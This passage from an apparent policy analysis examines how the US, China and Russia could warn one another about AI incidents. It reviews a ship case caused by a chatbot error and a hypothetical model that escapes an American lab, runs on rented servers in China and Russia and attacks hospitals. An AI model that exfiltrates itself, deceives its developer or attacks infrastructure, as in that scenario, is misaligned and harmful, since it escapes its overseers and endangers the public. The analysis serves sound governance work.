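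In this case, people failed to check a machine's answer, and no AI system was out of control. The channel would have been useless at the most dangerous moment, because the Americans believed they had found a weapons shipment and did not know they had an AI problem. They might have exposed the mistake by asking Beijing about the cargo, but they would have lost the element of surprise if the report had been true.

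Once they knew about the error, they could have told Beijing, but they had little reason to, since the operation had been called off and admitting the error would have been embarrassing. The channel would have mattered most if troops had boarded the ship. Washington would then have needed to explain within the hour that a chatbot had caused the mistake, and Chinese commanders would have had to decide whether to believe it.

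Wang suggests that the ship case led to the incident channel, though he admits that neither government has connected the two. He points to the timing of CNN's report on 18 September, the talks between Bessent and He Lifeng on the 20th, and the publication of the agreement on the 26th. This is conjecture, and the dates are weaker evidence than they look, because the White House had wanted an AI line in May and the press was already reporting on the September talks in July. Wang dates the incident to the spring, so American officials may have had it in mind before the May summit, but nobody has shown that they did.

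### A model leaves an American laboratory

Suppose an American developer discovers that a copy of an unreleased model is running outside its network. The copy hasn't hurt anyone yet, and no other country knows about it.

California's SB 53 might require the developer to report a runaway AI to the state, but an escape that injures no one would qualify only in certain cases, such as some in which the AI deceives the developer. The deadline is usually 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Federal policy mostly relies on companies to report voluntarily.

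No AI agreement obliges Washington to warn Beijing or Moscow about a runaway model. The September text is a promise to set up a channel and states no duty to use it. The nearest general rule comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. The court reasoned that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. An international lawyer could argue that the American government has a similar duty to warn countries the model might affect, once it knows that the model is out of control. But governments disagree about how far this principle applies to computer networks. China and Russia have no duties at this point because they do not yet know about the problem.

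### The model reaches rented servers in China

The quickest remedy for a runaway AI on rented servers in China is for the hosting company to suspend the account used to rent them, which requires no treaty. The company's staff would have to know that something was wrong, and they could learn this from a US government warning if Chinese officials passed it on.

The hosting company would have to report to the Chinese authorities only if the model did enough damage, and nothing obliges those authorities to tell Washington what they find.

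The incident channel also has a gap. As EconoTimes describes Bessent's plan, either government could notify the other of a serious incident involving *its* models. Read literally, that covers an American call about an American model but not a Chinese call about an American model on Chinese servers, even though Beijing could easily be the first to find it. Chinese officials would presumably call anyway if they wanted the model gone, but if they preferred to study it first, they could fairly say that no rule required them to call.

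If the model began attacking American hospitals from China, two older texts would invite Beijing to help:

- **The UN cyber norms of 2015.** Experts from 20 governments, including all three of these, agreed that states should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure. The norms are voluntary.
- **The US–China cyber agreement of 2015.** Each government promised to cooperate with the other's requests to reduce malicious cyber activity from its territory, in line with its own laws. This is part of the deal that Elly Rostoum considers mostly gone.

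Both texts concern "malicious" activity, and the drafters had human attackers in mind. A government that wanted to delay could therefore question whether a model acting without human direction can be malicious, though a government that wanted to help could ignore this problem.

American investigators would also want the server's logs. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval, so the request would have to go through the Chinese government. No text sets a deadline for an answer or requires Beijing to say whether it has deleted its copy of the model.

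### The model moves on to Russia

Chinese officials might be the only people who knew the model had gone to Russia. The September agreement doesn't specifically require them to tell Washington, though it would be natural to report the move as part of the same incident.

China and Russia have no publicly known arrangement for AI incidents. Their 2015 agreement on information security provides for contacts between the two governments and joint responses to threats, but it mostly concerns people using technology for hostile purposes. Their 2024 promise to consult regularly on AI was about policy. Beijing could still telephone Moscow, and probably would if a runaway model was attacking Chinese companies.

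Washington has no known AI arrangement with Moscow either, but it has two older ways to send a warning. One is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2013 could also carry messages about serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The centers' staff presumably get less practice now, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026)).

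The other text is the 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if it finds signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whatever the cause, so it would cover interference by a runaway AI. This is the clearest binding duty to warn another government in the example, but it applies only when the situation is already close to disaster.

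In Russia, operators of critical infrastructure must report computer incidents to a centre run by the Federal Security Service (FSB), but an ordinary hosting company might not have to. The authorities could cut off a server running a runaway AI, and UN norms encourage them to do so if it is attacking critical infrastructure abroad. No AI agreement obliges them to acknowledge an American warning or act on it.

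### What each pair of states has in place

The model in this example moves from the pair of countries with the most developed arrangements to pairs that have almost none for AI. As of early December 2026, the five steps of cooperation stood as follows:

| Step | US–China | US–Russia | China–Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Shared statement** | Yes, the Bletchley Declaration | None on AI control | Partly: Russia welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for human control |
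| **2. Standing dialogue** | Agreed, with one session confirmed | None on AI | Regular consultations agreed in 2024 |
| **3. Notice of incidents** | Agreed, but no public evidence that the channel works | None for AI; nuclear and cyber links could carry a message | None known for AI; general cyber contacts exist |
| **4. Exchange of technical facts** | None known | None known for AI | None known for AI |
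| **5. Coordinated action** | None | None | None |

The US–Russia gap on notification would be the easiest to narrow. The two governments could state that their 2013 cyber arrangement also covers AI systems acting without human direction. This would require no new office, inspections or trust in each other's intentions, though they would still have to decide how to respond to a message.
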